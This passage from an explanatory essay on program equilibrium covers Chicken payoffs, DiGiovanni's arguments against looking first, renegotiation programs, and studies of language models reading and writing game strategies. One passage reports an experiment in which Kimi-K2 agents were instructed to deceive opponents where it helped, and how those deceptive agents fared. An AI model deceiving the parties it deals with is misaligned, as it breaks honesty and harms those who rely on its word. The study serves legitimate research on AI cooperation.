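Alice would have done better to accept Bob's mix, and Bob would have done better to accept hers. But each would rather the other gave way. If they choose between the two mixes at random when both are willing to yield, their choice of rules is itself a game of Chicken:

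| | Bob insists | Bob yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice insists** | 1.4, 2.2 | 3, 3 |
| **Alice yields** | 2, 4 | 2.5, 3.5 |

If *q* is the probability that Bob insists, Alice expects 3 − 1.6*q* from insisting and 2.5 − 0.5*q* from yielding. She should insist if *q* is below 5/11, so she still has to predict what kind of program he chose.

### Why they might not look first

Bob could apparently avoid the clash by reading Alice's program before he chooses his own, but DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why Bob might not want to. DiGiovanni assumes that both agents can make fully credible conditional commitments and that neither has trouble learning the other's private information.

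If Alice's program can detect that Bob looked first, she has a reason to make it demand more in that case, because if he looks, he is probably planning to adapt to what he finds. Suppose looking guarantees Bob a payoff of 2. If he demands 4 without looking, he gets 4 with probability *p*, and otherwise they clash and he gets 1. His expected payoff from not looking is then 1 + 3*p*, which is better than looking if *p* is above 1/3.

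Bob could instead write a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two demands are incompatible. But Alice then has a reason to demand more from his program, and Bob has the same reason to demand more from hers if it also backs down. If Bob expects Alice to do this, he may write a program that never lowers its demand and accept the risk that the two demands will be incompatible.

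Separately chosen policies might still fit together if the agents reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's, but DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory is enough for this. Two agents with the same theory may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different computational shortcuts. Rational agents may fall into several groups, with members of each predicting one another well and outsiders badly.

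For the same reason, DiGiovanni is sceptical of using program equilibrium to predict what agents will do. The agents have a reason to commit before they know which program they must best-respond to. They could study each other's past behaviour, but they may have changed through learning since then, and the stakes may have been much lower.

This argument is based on incentives and includes no estimate of how often clashes would occur. DiGiovanni claims only that agents can't count on making compatible demands, and expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

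### Renegotiating a clash

Instead of preventing incompatible demands, agents might make them less damaging. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes *renegotiation programs*, which work as follows:

1. Each player chooses a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with ones that are better for everyone.
2. The programs work out what would happen if they both followed their defaults.
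3. If both rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, the programs carry it out.
4. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

In Chicken, the defaults could be the two fallbacks, with random choices that both programs can read in advance. The programs might agree to swerve whenever they would otherwise have crashed. Each would then get 2 instead of nothing in 35 per cent of games, which would raise Alice's average from 1.4 to 2.1 and Bob's from 2.2 to 2.9.

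DiGiovanni explains why this avoids the problem with softened demands. Bob's program renegotiates only if Alice's program makes the same demand that it would have made of Bob's default program. If Alice's program demands more because Bob's is willing to renegotiate, Bob's program goes back to its default.

The players still have to propose the same improvement. Bob might propose that whenever they would have crashed, he goes Straight and Alice swerves. Both would prefer this to a crash, but if Alice proposes that they both swerve, the proposals don't match and they still crash. The disagreement therefore remains, but it now affects only the games in which they would have crashed.

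Renegotiation might also change which defaults the players choose, and the improvement is certain only if the defaults stay the same. If Bob's default goes Straight 70 per cent of the time, then without renegotiation Alice gains only 0.1 by changing her default from going Straight half the time to always going Straight. If renegotiation turns crashes into mutual swerving, the same change raises her payoff from 2.1 to 2.9. If both players reason like this and always go Straight by default, they get 2 each, less than the 2.2 Bob got from the original clash.

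### Programs that language models read and write

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can handle such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read strategies. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. To make sure the models weren't relying on helpful names, they also tested one version with the comments removed and the strategy names disguised, and another with every name in the code scrambled.

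| Model | Original code | Strategy names disguised | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The better models clearly followed the code's logic, though they did worse on programs that randomise. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher. But the test is easier than the recognition task Alice faces, because it counts both tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation as cooperative. A model can therefore answer correctly without detecting that tit-for-tat retaliates.

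Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both players. Each program could read the other's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. Both players then saw the code and results and wrote new programs. Each run had ten such stages, and each pairing had ten runs. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

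The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other, but between games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o as a judge, and it classified only 9.9 per cent of later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The agents could have used a handshake, but they mostly relied on learning from repeated play.

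The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mixture. The simulation included only these three types, so another kind of program might have beaten them all.

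*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. This could extend program equilibrium to code that is too irregular for formal proof, but an approximate interpretation, unlike a proof, can be wrong.

Duclaux and colleagues used language models to find proofs instead. Over about two months, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and Lean checked every step, so they didn't have to trust the models' reasoning. This is a lot of work for a small collection of short programs, but it was done before any game, and a player could reuse the results.

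With eight of these programs, Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players always cooperate, others in which they always defect, and one in which they both cooperate with probability 11/18. When they let successful programs spread through a population, every starting mixture they sampled ended in full cooperation. That result assumes an answer to the unsolved problem about failed searches, which affects two of the pairings. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of the mixtures ended in full cooperation. All the successful programs aimed for mutual cooperation, whereas Alice and Bob disagree about who should go Straight more often.
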